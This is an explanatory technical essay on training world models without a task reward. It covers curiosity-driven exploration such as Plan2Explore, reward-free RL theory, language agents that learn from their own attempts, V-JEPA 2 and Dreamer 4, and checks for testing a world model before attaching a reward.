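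If several models train on the same data, their disagreement is a better sign of what remains to be learned. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built an agent called Plan2Explore on this idea. Alongside a Dreamer-style world model, it trains K = 5 small networks to predict the encoding of the next image. They start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. The reward for taking action a in latent state s is the variance of their predictions μₖ around the average prediction μ̄:

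D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

Suppose each network predicts a single number. For a cupboard the robot has never opened, they might predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, and the reward is the sample variance, 0.38/4 = 0.095. For a random pixel with plenty of data, all five predict about 0.5. Every prediction is wrong, but the networks agree, so the reward is close to zero. The method can fail when five similar networks agree on a wrong answer about a place none of them has data from, because the agent then has no incentive to go there.

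Plan2Explore starts with a few random episodes. It trains the world model and the five networks on them, then trains an exploration policy on sequences that the world model generates, with disagreement as the reward. The policy acts in the real environment to collect new experience for the dataset, and the cycle repeats.

The agent can also compute disagreement for imagined futures, whereas it can compute prediction error only after it has reached a place and observed the outcome, when the place is already less novel. To measure how much planning ahead helps, Sekar and colleagues built a version that could plan only one step beyond its recorded experience. After a million exploration steps and 150,000 steps with a task reward, this version averaged 259 on eight simulated control tasks, while the full agent averaged 644.

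The largest comparison involving Plan2Explore covers 20 such tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. The exploring agents took 3.5 million steps without a task reward, then received the reward function and trained a new policy entirely inside the world model. Plan2Explore averaged 564, compared with 489 for an agent that had explored by seeking prediction error and 342 for one that had acted at random. A standard Dreamer agent, which had the task reward throughout, averaged 695.

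Plan2Explore's average score was 81% of Dreamer's, which is impressive for an agent that explored without knowing the task. Sekar and colleagues describe it as almost matching Dreamer, but the gap was large on some tasks. Plan2Explore scored 183 at making a four-legged body walk, where Dreamer scored 921. Random action scored only 1 at making a simulated cheetah run, against 784 for Plan2Explore, but was slightly better than Plan2Explore at balancing a pole. These environments contain no screens of static, so they hardly test the main advantage of disagreement over prediction error.

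Another experiment by Sekar and colleagues more directly supports gathering data separately. They trained Dreamer to make the cheetah run forward, then used its recorded experience to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. These policies did about as badly as those trained on data from random exploration, while Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks. Dreamer had pursued only one reward, so it had gathered too little experience for the other tasks.

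### Later curiosity methods

Some later methods reward learning progress, which is how much an update reduces the model's prediction error. If the error on a screen of static is 7.07 both before and after an update, the reward is zero. *Curiosity-Critic* rewards improvement in cumulative prediction error, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* also proposes monitoring progress. Other methods apply curiosity in more practical settings. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses disagreement to pretrain driving models without a task reward, and *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a world model's curiosity signal to help a robot collect images that will improve its vision.

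Other recent work brings the task reward back into exploration. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) estimates model error by disagreement, as Plan2Explore does, but directs exploration towards the factors that matter for a set of tasks and takes the tasks' rewards into account when ordering them. *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses no ensemble. Its agent explores where its candidate action sequences differ most in predicted return, which it can compute only once there is a reward to predict. Like value equivalence, these methods suit engineers who already know the tasks.

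### A benchmark for pretraining without a task reward

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common test for such methods. An agent controls a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged walker or robot arm for up to two million steps without a task reward. It then gets 100,000 steps to learn one of 12 tasks, such as flipping over or reaching for a corner. None of the eight methods tested solved the benchmark, but all eight were model-free.

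In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) gave the agents world models. They report scores as a percentage of the score of an agent that learned with the task reward and much more task experience. DreamerV2 without pretraining reached 28% in 100,000 steps, while Plan2Explore reached 77%. Their own method reached 94% with a different curiosity reward, additional planning and a more selective choice of what to keep from pretraining.

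The world model gave the largest benefit, so they always kept it. They always discarded the value function, because it had learned to estimate future curiosity reward and consistently made the agent worse. The exploration policy helped the two walkers, because their task reward is frequent and lively movement is a good start. It harmed the arm, which kept moving away from the particular spot it had to find. Random pretraining was among the better choices for the arm.

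Rajeswar and colleagues caution that the environment hardly changes between pretraining and the task, which favours world models. In a harder test that added delays, noise and altered bodies after pretraining, their pretrained agents still did better than agents that started from scratch with the same 100,000 steps.

### How much experience is enough for any goal

An engineer can't learn from these experiments whether the data will be good enough for the next goal. Jin and colleagues prove that it can be when the world's states and actions are few enough to list. Their world has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent explores without any reward information. It then receives a reward function and must compute a policy from its recorded data alone.

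The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − p, a certain algorithm finds a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any number of reward functions at once, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. The number of exploration episodes is at most:

c · [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε], where ι = log(SAH/(pε)) and c is a constant

For small ε the first term dominates. Halving the permitted error then takes roughly four times as many episodes.

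The data must cover every state that matters, so the proof has to show that the agent can ignore states that are nearly impossible to reach. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ = ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, so any policy has a probability below SHδ of meeting an insignificant state during an episode. An episode's total reward is at most H, so ignoring these states reduces expected reward by less than SH²δ = ε/2.

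For each action in a significant state, the data must include that state and action together at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as the policy that most often reaches the state and takes the action. With S = 50 states, A = 4 actions and H = 20 steps, 2SAH is 8,000. If the best policy for reaching the pantry at step 12 and opening its door succeeds in 10% of episodes, the data must include this in at least one in 80,000 episodes on average.

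The algorithm collects such data by using artificial rewards. For each state and step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then uses an existing reinforcement-learning method to find policies that reach that state at that step. Once there, these policies choose an action at random. The algorithm then runs policies drawn at random from the full set, counts how often each action led from one state to another, and uses the frequencies as its world model. Any standard planner can use this model once a real reward is given.

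Jin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better, since any method with this guarantee needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. Learning for one known reward takes on the order of SAH²/ε². With 50 states, preparing for every possible goal therefore takes about 50 times as many episodes. Similarly, in value equivalence, a model that serves every goal has to be complete.

The agent needs far less experience if it only has to prepare for a limited number of goals. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm for N reward functions whose sample requirement grows with the number of states S rather than S², and only with the logarithm of N. Preparing for a million goals then takes about twice as much experience as preparing for a thousand. Engineers who can describe a broad family of likely goals may not need to gather enough experience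 for every conceivable one.

The theorem isn't directly useful for a robot with a camera. Even if every pixel were only black or white, the 64-by-64 screen of the ball game would have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible images, or about 10¹²³³. A bound that grows with S² is useless at that size. The algorithm also treats all states as unrelated, so moving a cup by one pixel would create a new state to learn from scratch.

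A neural network generalises between similar images, but a guarantee of efficient exploration then requires assumptions about how the world is structured. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that the natural assumption that the value of acting optimally is a linear function of known features isn't enough, because reward-free exploration still needs on the order of 2ᴴ samples in some worlds that satisfy it. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) argues that this result covers too broad a class of worlds to be informative about narrower ones, and gives an efficient method for worlds whose dynamics are a linear mixture of known components. A deep network that has to learn its own latent state from images fits neither assumption, so engineers have to rely on experiments like those of Sekar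 and Rajeswar.

### Language agents that learn from their own attempts

A language agent is a language model that acts, for instance by clicking links or calling software tools. Its pretraining text describes many consequences of actions, but not necessarily those of its own clicks on a particular website. Developers usually train such agents on expert demonstrations, which have the same gap as those used to train robots.

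Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, fill this gap by having the agent try alternatives. At each state sᵢ in a demonstration, the untrained agent proposes K actions that differ from the expert's. It carries each one out and records the resulting state. The language model then learns to predict these results as text, with the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(sᵢʲ | sᵢ, aᵢʲ)

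Here aᵢʲ is the j-th alternative action and sᵢʲ is the state that followed. If the agent enters an invalid date on a flight-booking site, the model learns to predict the error message. The model then trains on the expert's actions. The prediction stage uses no reward, although the demonstrations determine where the agent tries alternative actions.

Zhang and colleagues report improvements over imitation alone in eight environments. In one of them, a text simulation of household chores called ALFWorld, success rose from 78.1% to 82.8% on familiar kinds of task and from 64.1% to 70.3% on unfamiliar ones. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reproduced this comparison and found much smaller gains, from 84.9% to 85.6% and from 77.6% to 78.1%. These smaller gains are within the margin of error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

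The same paper introduces RWML, a method that needs no demonstrations. The agent attempts each training task several times, and the method records what followed each action without using whether the attempt succeeded. The language model then reasons about an action and predicts its result. A separate, frozen network encodes the predicted and actual results as vectors. The reward is 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise, so a prediction with the same meaning but different wording can still count as correct.

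Training compares several predictions for the same action. If two of eight earn the reward, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct prediction gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the higher-scoring predictions more likely.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld and in τ²-Bench, where the agent handles customer-service requests.

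| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original language model | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Next-word prediction of results | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Next-word prediction, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RWML improved the agents before they received any reward for success, and the advantage remained once they did. Ordinary next-word prediction on the same data made them worse at acting until the task reward reversed the decline. How a language agent learns to predict seems to matter as much as the data.

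RWML trains prediction with reinforcement learning, but it is still self-supervised because the model can increase its reward only by better predicting the recorded results of actions the agent has already taken. A curiosity reward, by contrast, changes what the agent does. RWML still doesn't fully separate learning the world model from learning to do tasks, because it starts from language models that developers have already post-trained to follow instructions, and those models gather the data while attempting tasks. The same weights also serve as both world model and policy, as they do in early experience, so there is no separate predictor to extract and inspect.

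### Curiosity is a reward

In this literature, "reward-free" means only that there is no task reward. Plan2Explore trains a policy and a value function on disagreement, and the algorithm in Jin and colleagues' proof trains a policy for every reward it constructs. Laskin and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining in reinforcement learning, unlike in vision or language, involves learning behaviour as well as representations. These results fit Byrnes's expectation that a brain-like AGI would need a curiosity drive early in training, though they come mostly from small simulated bodies.

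A curiosity reward gives the system something to pursue before the task reward exists. This matters little to an engineer who wants a model that can serve many goals, because a curiosity reward can leave the losses separate and spreads the data more widely than a task reward would. It matters a good deal, though, to someone who hoped to study the system before it pursues anything. For example, a curious kitchen robot may break plates until its models' predictions about the shards agree, because the pattern of shards is hard to predict and the reward of −5 for breakages doesn't exist yet.

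In a Plan2Explore agent, at least, the world model and the exploration policy are separate networks. The engineer can delete the policy and value function and keep the world model, or train a new world model on the recorded experience. Either way, no reward has directly adjusted the world model's weights, although the curiosity-driven policy determined what data it could learn from.

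## Two systems trained in stages: V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4

Engineers have trained deep networks in this order since at least 2018. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a car-racing game. They used the recordings to train one network that compresses each image into 32 numbers and another that predicts the next 32 from the present ones and the action. Neither network had access to the game's reward. They then trained a policy to collect as much reward as possible. The policy had 867 parameters, against about 4.8 million in the world model, and averaged 906 points over 100 races, where 900 counts as solving the game. The world model and the policy were trained in separate stages, with separate losses and separate data. In a second game, where the agent dodges fireballs, the policy trained entirely inside the model, so the model also had to predict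 when the agent would die. This amounted to predicting reward, because the reward was the number of steps survived. Ha and Schmidhuber thought random play was enough only because both games were simple.

V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4, both from 2025, learn from recordings of people instead of random play. They show how well the staged approach works in harder settings, though Dreamer 4 only partly separates learning the world model from learning the reward.

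### V-JEPA 2: from internet video to a robot arm

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped build at Meta, closely follows his plan for machines to learn mostly by watching. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training followed by planning, with no reward at any point.

The first stage uses more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. Assran and colleagues hid patches of each clip and trained a predictor and an encoder with up to a billion parameters to fill in the encodings of the hidden patches. Because the videos have no recorded actions, this model can't yet predict the effects of a robot's movements.

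For the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters. They trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which a person steers a robot arm over a table. They included failed attempts and ignored any notes on what the person was trying to do or whether it worked. The first stage used more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of these robot recordings.

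Each recorded frame comes with seven numbers sₖ that describe the gripper: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The action aₖ is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, a quarter of a second later. With zₖ for the frozen encoder's output, the loss is:

loss = average over k of ‖P(a₁, s₁, z₁, …, aₖ, sₖ, zₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖₁ + ‖P(a₁, a₂; s₁, z₁) − z₃‖₁

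P is the predictor, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two encodings. The first term measures the error in predictions one step ahead. The second makes the predictor work from its own output for one step, as it may have to do during planning.

### Planning towards a goal image

To give the arm a task, an engineer supplies a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in a new position. The encoder turns this picture into an encoding z_g, and a planner looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it:

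distance = ‖P(â₁, …, â_T; sₖ, zₖ) − z_g‖₁

Here T is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. A real encoding has about 360,000 numbers, but suppose it had two and the goal was (3, 1). If the predictor outputs (2, 1) for a move to the left and (5, 2) for a move to the right, the distances from the goal are 1 and 3, so the arm moves left.

The planner can't test every possible movement, so it searches using the cross-entropy method. It draws random values for each part of the action from a bell curve, runs the resulting actions through the predictor, and keeps the few with the smallest distances. It then fits new bell curves to those few and draws again. For instance, if the best three actions in the first batch move the arm sideways by 3, 5 and 7 cm, the sideways movements in the next batch are centred on 5 cm with a spread of about 2 cm. After ten rounds of 800 samples each, the planner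 takes the centre of the final curves as its plan. The arm carries out the first action, and the planner then plans again.

The arm can tolerate a fairly inaccurate model because it replans after every movement. In one reaching test, the correct movement was 10 cm to one side, but the predicted distance was smallest at about 5 cm. The arm would therefore move in the right direction but only about half as far as it should, and it could make up the rest in later steps.

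Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid recordings, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy pretrained on more than a million recordings, and Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, pretrained on 20 million hours of video. They fine-tuned Octo to imitate the people in Droid. They also fine-tuned Cosmos on Droid and planned with it in the same way as with their own system, but they report Cosmos results only from the second laboratory. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

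| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 0 | 60 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 | – | 60 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 | – | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 | 0 | 50 |

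V-JEPA 2 did at least as well as the other models tested at every task. The individual figures are rough, since eight successes in ten trials could plausibly come from a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The arm also did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, which is odd because the longer task includes a grasp. But the advantage over Octo at placing a cup, 16 successes out of 20 against 3, is too large to be explained by chance.

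The comparison with Cosmos is less even. Cosmos is so slow that the planner drew only 80 samples per round instead of 800, and each action still took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. According to Assran and colleagues, nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, so there may be better ways to do it. The result still supports their practical point that planning takes much less computation when the model doesn't have to generate video.

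V-JEPA 2 also had a good deal of human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner worked towards each in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 steps. With only the last image, it would also have had to find the actions for reaching and grasping the object. That requires planning over many steps, where prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the picture which direction is left for the arm.

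### Later JEPA world models

Several groups have since tried to improve the second stage. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the frozen V-JEPA encoder but trains the action predictor on a large mixture of demonstrations from different kinds of robot, and measures how performance changes with predictor size and the amount of data. Because its data differ so much from V-JEPA 2's, the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

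*Slot-JEPA* (2026) gives the predictor a latent state organised around objects. Its overall success rate on a set of arm tasks with image goals was 86.1%, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2. The rates for placing objects were 76.7% and zero, respectively. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its overall rate to 58.3%, so a good part of the gain came from better prediction of what actions do, without any change to the encoder's video pretraining.

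Another weakness of V-JEPA 2 is that it predicts a single outcome even when several are possible. If a cup might either stay upright or tip over, the prediction may fall somewhere between the two. *VJEPA* (2026), where the V stands for "variational", instead predicts a probability distribution over future latent states, which lets a planner take risk into account. Like the earlier changes, this one doesn't need a reward. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), only theory and toy experiments support the method so far.

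### Dreamer 4: from recorded play to a diamond

In *Minecraft*, a player who wants a diamond has to chop wood, make progressively better tools, and dig. An experienced human takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained to do this from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, without practising in the game. The motivation was robotics, where letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world can be slow and dangerous.

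The first phase trains the world model. One network learns to compress each frame by reconstructing it, often with patches missing. Hafner and colleagues then freeze this network and train a second, larger one to predict the compressed frames. It sees earlier frames, the player's actions and a noisy version z̃ of the compressed frame z, and has to recover the clean one:

z̃ = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × z

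During training, the signal level τ ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). To generate a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

The policy will later practise on generated frames, so generating them has to be fast. A basic version of the model took 64 steps per frame and produced 0.8 frames per second. Using only 4 steps raised the speed to 9.1 frames per second, but a standard measure of error in generated video rose from 306 to 875. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the model to jump in one large step to where two smaller steps would have taken it, which brought the error down to 329 at the same speed. Further changes reduced the error to 57 and raised the speed to 21 frames per second, slightly faster than the game runs.

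The second phase introduces tasks and rewards. Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe, and used event records in the dataset to mark where a player completed one. They then added inputs to the model that specify a task, along with small networks that predict the player's next actions a and the task's rewards r from an internal summary hₜ:

loss = −Σₙ ln p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) − Σₙ ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ), for n = 0 to 8

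Training on the actions gives the agent a policy that imitates the players. This training also adjusts the world model, which continues to train on video prediction.

Two precautions limit how this affects the model's predictions. The part of the network that predicts frames has no access to the task, since otherwise the model might learn to predict a diamond whenever the task is to mine one, whatever the agent does. The video loss also excludes the half of the training sequences in this phase that show a player completing a task, because training on so many successes would make the model predict success too often.

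In the third phase, the policy trains inside the world model. Starting from a moment in a recording, the policy picks actions, the model generates what follows, and the reward predictor scores it. A value function trains on the same generated sequences. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the value function predicted and less likely if it turns out worse, regardless of the size of the difference. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitating policy it started from, which also limits model exploitation. The world model stays frozen, though Hafner and colleagues report a small benefit from training it further in this phase.

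In the test, the agent worked through a fixed list of 25 instructions that Hafner and colleagues had written in advance, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. The list is probably essential because their discount factor is 0.997 per action. At that rate, a reward 1,000 actions away counts for about 5% of its value, and a diamond 24,000 actions away for practically nothing. Like the arm with its three goal images, the agent reached a distant goal because people had divided it into nearer ones.

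For three of the items, the table shows the percentage of 1,000 hour-long episodes in which each agent obtained the item. VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of online video, which another network had labeled with predicted actions. Gemma 3 is a Google model pretrained on text and images.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
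| VPT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Full Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in only seven of 1,000 episodes, but no other agent trained solely on recordings found any. The results for the iron pickaxe are more informative about the world model. An imitating agent that started from the world model obtained the pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes, compared with 0.6% for one trained from scratch, and practice inside the model raised the rate to 29.0%. Some of the first gain may come from additional data, since the world model trained on all the recordings, while the agent trained from scratch saw only the parts in which players completed a task. Still, the world model was a better starting point than Gemma 3, which had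 much more pretraining.

### How many actions need labels

The diamond agent had the players' actions for all of its recordings. In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained world models on the same 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only part of it. They compared each model's predictions with what really happened, using two measures of image similarity. On each measure, 0% is the score of a model trained without actions, and 100% is the score of a model trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53% on one measure and 75% on the other. With 100 hours, or about 4% of the total, it scored 85% and 100%.

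They also supplied actions only for *Minecraft*'s ordinary landscape, then tested the model in two other regions of the game that look very different and that it had seen only in unlabelled video. It scored 76% and 80%. This suggests that what a model learns about its own actions in one place can carry over to places it has seen only on video. A kitchen robot pretrained on other people's kitchens would need this ability. But the predictions cover only 16 frames, less than a second of play, and Hafner and colleagues did not train an agent to obtain diamonds using the partly labelled data. They also leave to future work pretraining on general internet video, which V-JEPA 2 already does.

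### The loop in earlier Dreamer agents

Earlier Dreamer agents have no such phases. In Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3, the world model, value function and policy all train at once while the agent plays. The policy picks an action, and the game returns an image and a reward, which the agent stores. The agent then draws a batch of stored experience and updates the world model on it, including the reward predictor. The model and policy generate imagined 16-step sequences starting from the states in that batch, and the value function and policy train on these sequences. The updated policy picks the next actions, so reward shapes the agent's experience from soon after the start, as it did in the kitchen robot's week.

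*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Ha and Schmidhuber trained separate networks to compress images and to predict them, and that the earlier Dreamer agents merged the two into one jointly trained model. Dreamer 4 separates them again, so at least its image encoder never trains on reward.

| | V-JEPA 2 | Dreamer 4 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate losses | Yes, there is no reward loss | In the first phase only; later, errors about reward adjust the model | No |
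| Separate stages | Yes, the goal image arrives after all training | Yes, though the second phase changes the model again | No |
| Separate data | Yes, but people chose the actions | Yes, but people chose the actions | No |

Neither system shows how much learning the world model before adding reward helps or hurts. DreamerV3 also found diamonds, with 1,400 hours of its own play and no human recordings. However, it received smaller images and direct inventory data, and it used simplified crafting actions, so comparing it with Dreamer 4 is weak evidence about the effect of training order. Nobody has yet, at close to this scale, trained the same agent on the same recordings with reward from the start and with reward added later.

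### Where human purposes enter

Neither system gathered its training data by pursuing a reward, but people made the recordings for their own purposes and chose which ones to use. Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source of YouTube video to keep scenes resembling those in four existing datasets, most of which show people doing things such as cooking. This raised the average score of a smaller version of the encoder by 1.4 percentage points on tests of recognising actions and objects. Such filtering is a mild human influence on what the model learns, comparable to choosing good books for a language model.

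The people who steered the robot arms had a more direct influence. V-JEPA 2 learns what follows from each movement rather than learning to copy the operators, so its planner can choose a movement that none of them would have made. But the predictor is only reliable for movements like theirs. Assran and colleagues limited each planned movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the recordings.

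Purposeful recordings can also mislead a model about cause and effect, as with the wet glasses that nearly always ended up on a rack. Hafner and colleagues saw Oasis, an earlier world model of *Minecraft*, add large structures on its own after a person playing inside it had placed a few blocks. They take this as a sign that Oasis doesn't understand the game's mechanics, but the structures could equally reflect what the recorded players were trying to do. In Dreamer 4's world model, a person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis. So a model can learn from purposeful play and still predict the results of other choices, at least over short periods. Dreamer 4 predicts from only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in its imagined inventory sometimes change for no reason.

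Dreamer 4 goes further than V-JEPA 2 because its second phase trains it to act as the players did. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the agent can already pursue 20 tasks roughly as a human would, and a penalty in the third phase keeps it close to that behaviour. An engineer who wanted to examine the system before it had anything like a goal would have to do so after the first phase and before the second. Even the data used in the first phase may have been shaped by reward. Hafner and colleagues also trained a version of the world model on 180 hours of robot recordings, and people could use that model to steer an imagined arm to pick up objects or flip a bowl. Some of the recordings came from a robot following a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

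### Learning after the last stage

V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 stop learning when training ends. If the robot arm controlled by V-JEPA 2 misses the rim of a cup because the model slightly mispredicts where the gripper will go, the miss doesn't change the model, and the arm may well miss the same way again. Dreamer 4 can't learn from the 993 episodes in which it failed to find a diamond. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future versions could use small amounts of corrective experience from the game and discover their own intermediate goals, but have tested neither.

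This is a large gap for anyone who hopes to build a general agent this way, because people keep learning about the world throughout life, mostly through things they do for a reason. Both systems also depend on people having already recorded something close to the required behaviour, so neither had to discover anything that no human had filmed.

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating the process. The agent would act in the real environment with its latest policy, retrain the world model on the new recordings, and then improve the policy inside the model. The model would have to predict the reward and the agent's own actions as well as the next observation, so that skills the policy has learned pass into the model. From the second round on, reward would affect both the data the model learns from and what it is trained to predict.

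## Testing the finished model and attaching a reward

After reward-free training, an engineer has a network that predicts the results of each action, but nothing yet that ranks those results. This is a good time to test the network, because any fault must be in its predictions. Once the engineer adds a reward, a robot could break a plate because of a bad model, a bad reward or a planner that searches badly, and it takes much more work to tell which.

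The tests are easy to follow in a very small world, such as a corridor with four rooms, A, B, C and D, in a row. An agent can try to move left or right. The move succeeds nine times in ten, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. A perfect world model of this corridor consists only of those probabilities.

### Checks before attaching a reward

The most basic test measures the model's prediction error on recordings it wasn't trained on. It's best to hold back whole recordings, preferably from other kitchens. If the engineer holds back random frames instead, nearly identical neighbours stay in the training data and the test becomes too easy. The model receives the start of a recording and the actions that followed, then predicts 1, 5, 20 or 50 steps ahead, using its own earlier predictions as input.

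The long runs matter because small errors can accumulate. Suppose the corridor model puts the chance of a successful move at 0.95 instead of 0.9. After one move, it is off by 0.05. The true chance of getting from A to D in three moves is 0.9³, or 0.73, but the model predicts 0.86. For ten moves along a longer corridor, the true chance is 0.35 and the model predicts 0.60.

A useful baseline is a predictor that assumes nothing will change. In a kitchen, this baseline does well for a second or so because most of the room stands still. A world model that does worse than the baseline at 20 steps isn't ready for a planner that looks 20 steps ahead. With a JEPA, the raw error means little because a collapsed encoder would have zero error, so the engineer should also check how much the encodings vary between recordings.

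Another useful check is to repeat the test with actions from a different recording. If the error barely rises, the model is predicting from what people usually do, not from the actions, like the video model that predicts every wet glass will end up on the rack.

A model with low overall error can still have a latent state that lacks facts that the reward depends on, as happened with the tiny ball in the video game. An engineer can check for a fact, such as whether a plate is cracked, with a probe. This is a small network like the one Maes and colleagues trained to read a block's angle from the latent state. If the probe does no better on new frames than always guessing the average, the latent state either lacks the fact or holds it in a form that a simple predictor can't use. A larger probe can help distinguish these two cases.

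The engineer should probe predicted states as well as encoded ones, because a planner will evaluate the predictions. A model might encode a crack in a plate that is in view but lose it three steps into a prediction. A reward for keeping plates intact can't work if the latent state doesn't distinguish cracked plates from whole ones, so a failed probe is a reason to go back to training. Choosing what to probe reintroduces human purposes in a mild form. The label "cracked" isn't a reward, but the engineer chose to probe for cracks because of what the robot would later have to do.

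The slowest check is to pick random situations from the held-back recordings and have a planner try to reach them, as V-JEPA 2's planner did with goal images. It helps to compare the model's predicted final distance to the goal with the actual one. If the model predicted success but the agent ended up somewhere else, the model is wrong about something on the route. If even the predicted distance stayed large, the planner may have searched too little, or the model may be missing a route that exists.

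Random goals can expose faults that held-back recordings can't. Suppose nobody in any recording walked through the doorway between rooms B and C, and the model treats that doorway as a wall. Its prediction error on the held-back recordings is still low, because nobody in them uses the doorway. But the agent can plan only 4 of the 12 possible trips from one room to another, those between A and B and those between C and D.

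This last check is not quite reward-free, because the planner uses the distance to the goal as a score to minimize. During each trial the system therefore has something very like a goal, even if the engineer keeps its weights frozen. Someone who wants to study a system that only predicts should finish the other checks first.

### From a reward to values

Now put a prize worth 1 in room D, end the episode when the agent gets there, and discount each step by 0.9. If the agent in C tries to move right, it reaches D with probability 0.9 and is still in C with probability 0.1. The value of C is therefore:

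V(C) = 0.9 × [0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × V(C)]

Solving this gives V(C) = 0.81/0.91, or 0.890. Room B leads to C in the same way that C leads to D, so V(B) is 0.890², or 0.792. By the same reasoning, V(A) is 0.890³, or 0.705. The agent moves right in every room because the room to the right always has the higher value.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize in D | 0.705 | 0.792 | 0.890 | 1 |
| Prize in A | 1 | 0.890 | 0.792 | 0.705 |

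When the owner moves the prize to A, the values become a mirror image of what they were. The agent needs no new experience of the corridor, because the chance that a move succeeds doesn't depend on where the prize is.

The mistaken model, with its success rate of 0.95, gives C, B and A values of 0.895, 0.802 and 0.718 and chooses exactly the same moves. The missing doorway is far more harmful, because an agent in A would then give a prize in D no value. The size of a prediction error is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do, which is the main reason to use random goals.

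In the corridor, attaching a reward means writing a 1 next to the letter D. Latent states learned from images have no such letters, so the engineer has to find another way to connect the reward to the states it is meant for. In a large world, the engineer also needs a way to compute the values that takes less computation.

### Fitting a reward predictor

The most direct way to attach a reward is to label some states with their rewards and train a small network to predict the labels from the latent state. A planner or policy can then use the predictor to score imagined futures. Stopping the predictor's gradients from reaching the world model, as in the Dreamer experiments, leaves the world model unchanged.

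The number of labels depends on how much of the work the latent state has already done. Suppose it has 200 numbers and the reward is roughly a weighted sum of them:

r̂ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀₀z₂₀₀ + b

There are 201 unknowns, so the engineer needs at least 201 labels even if every label is exact. Human ratings are noisy, and by a standard result for fitting weighted sums, the noise adds an expected squared error of about 201/n times its variance, where n is the number of labels. About 2,000 labels therefore bring the extra error down to a tenth of that variance. Fitting a weighted sum to the raw pixels of a 64-by-64 image would involve 4,097 unknowns, and it would probably fail anyway, because "the plate is in the rack" isn't a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses.

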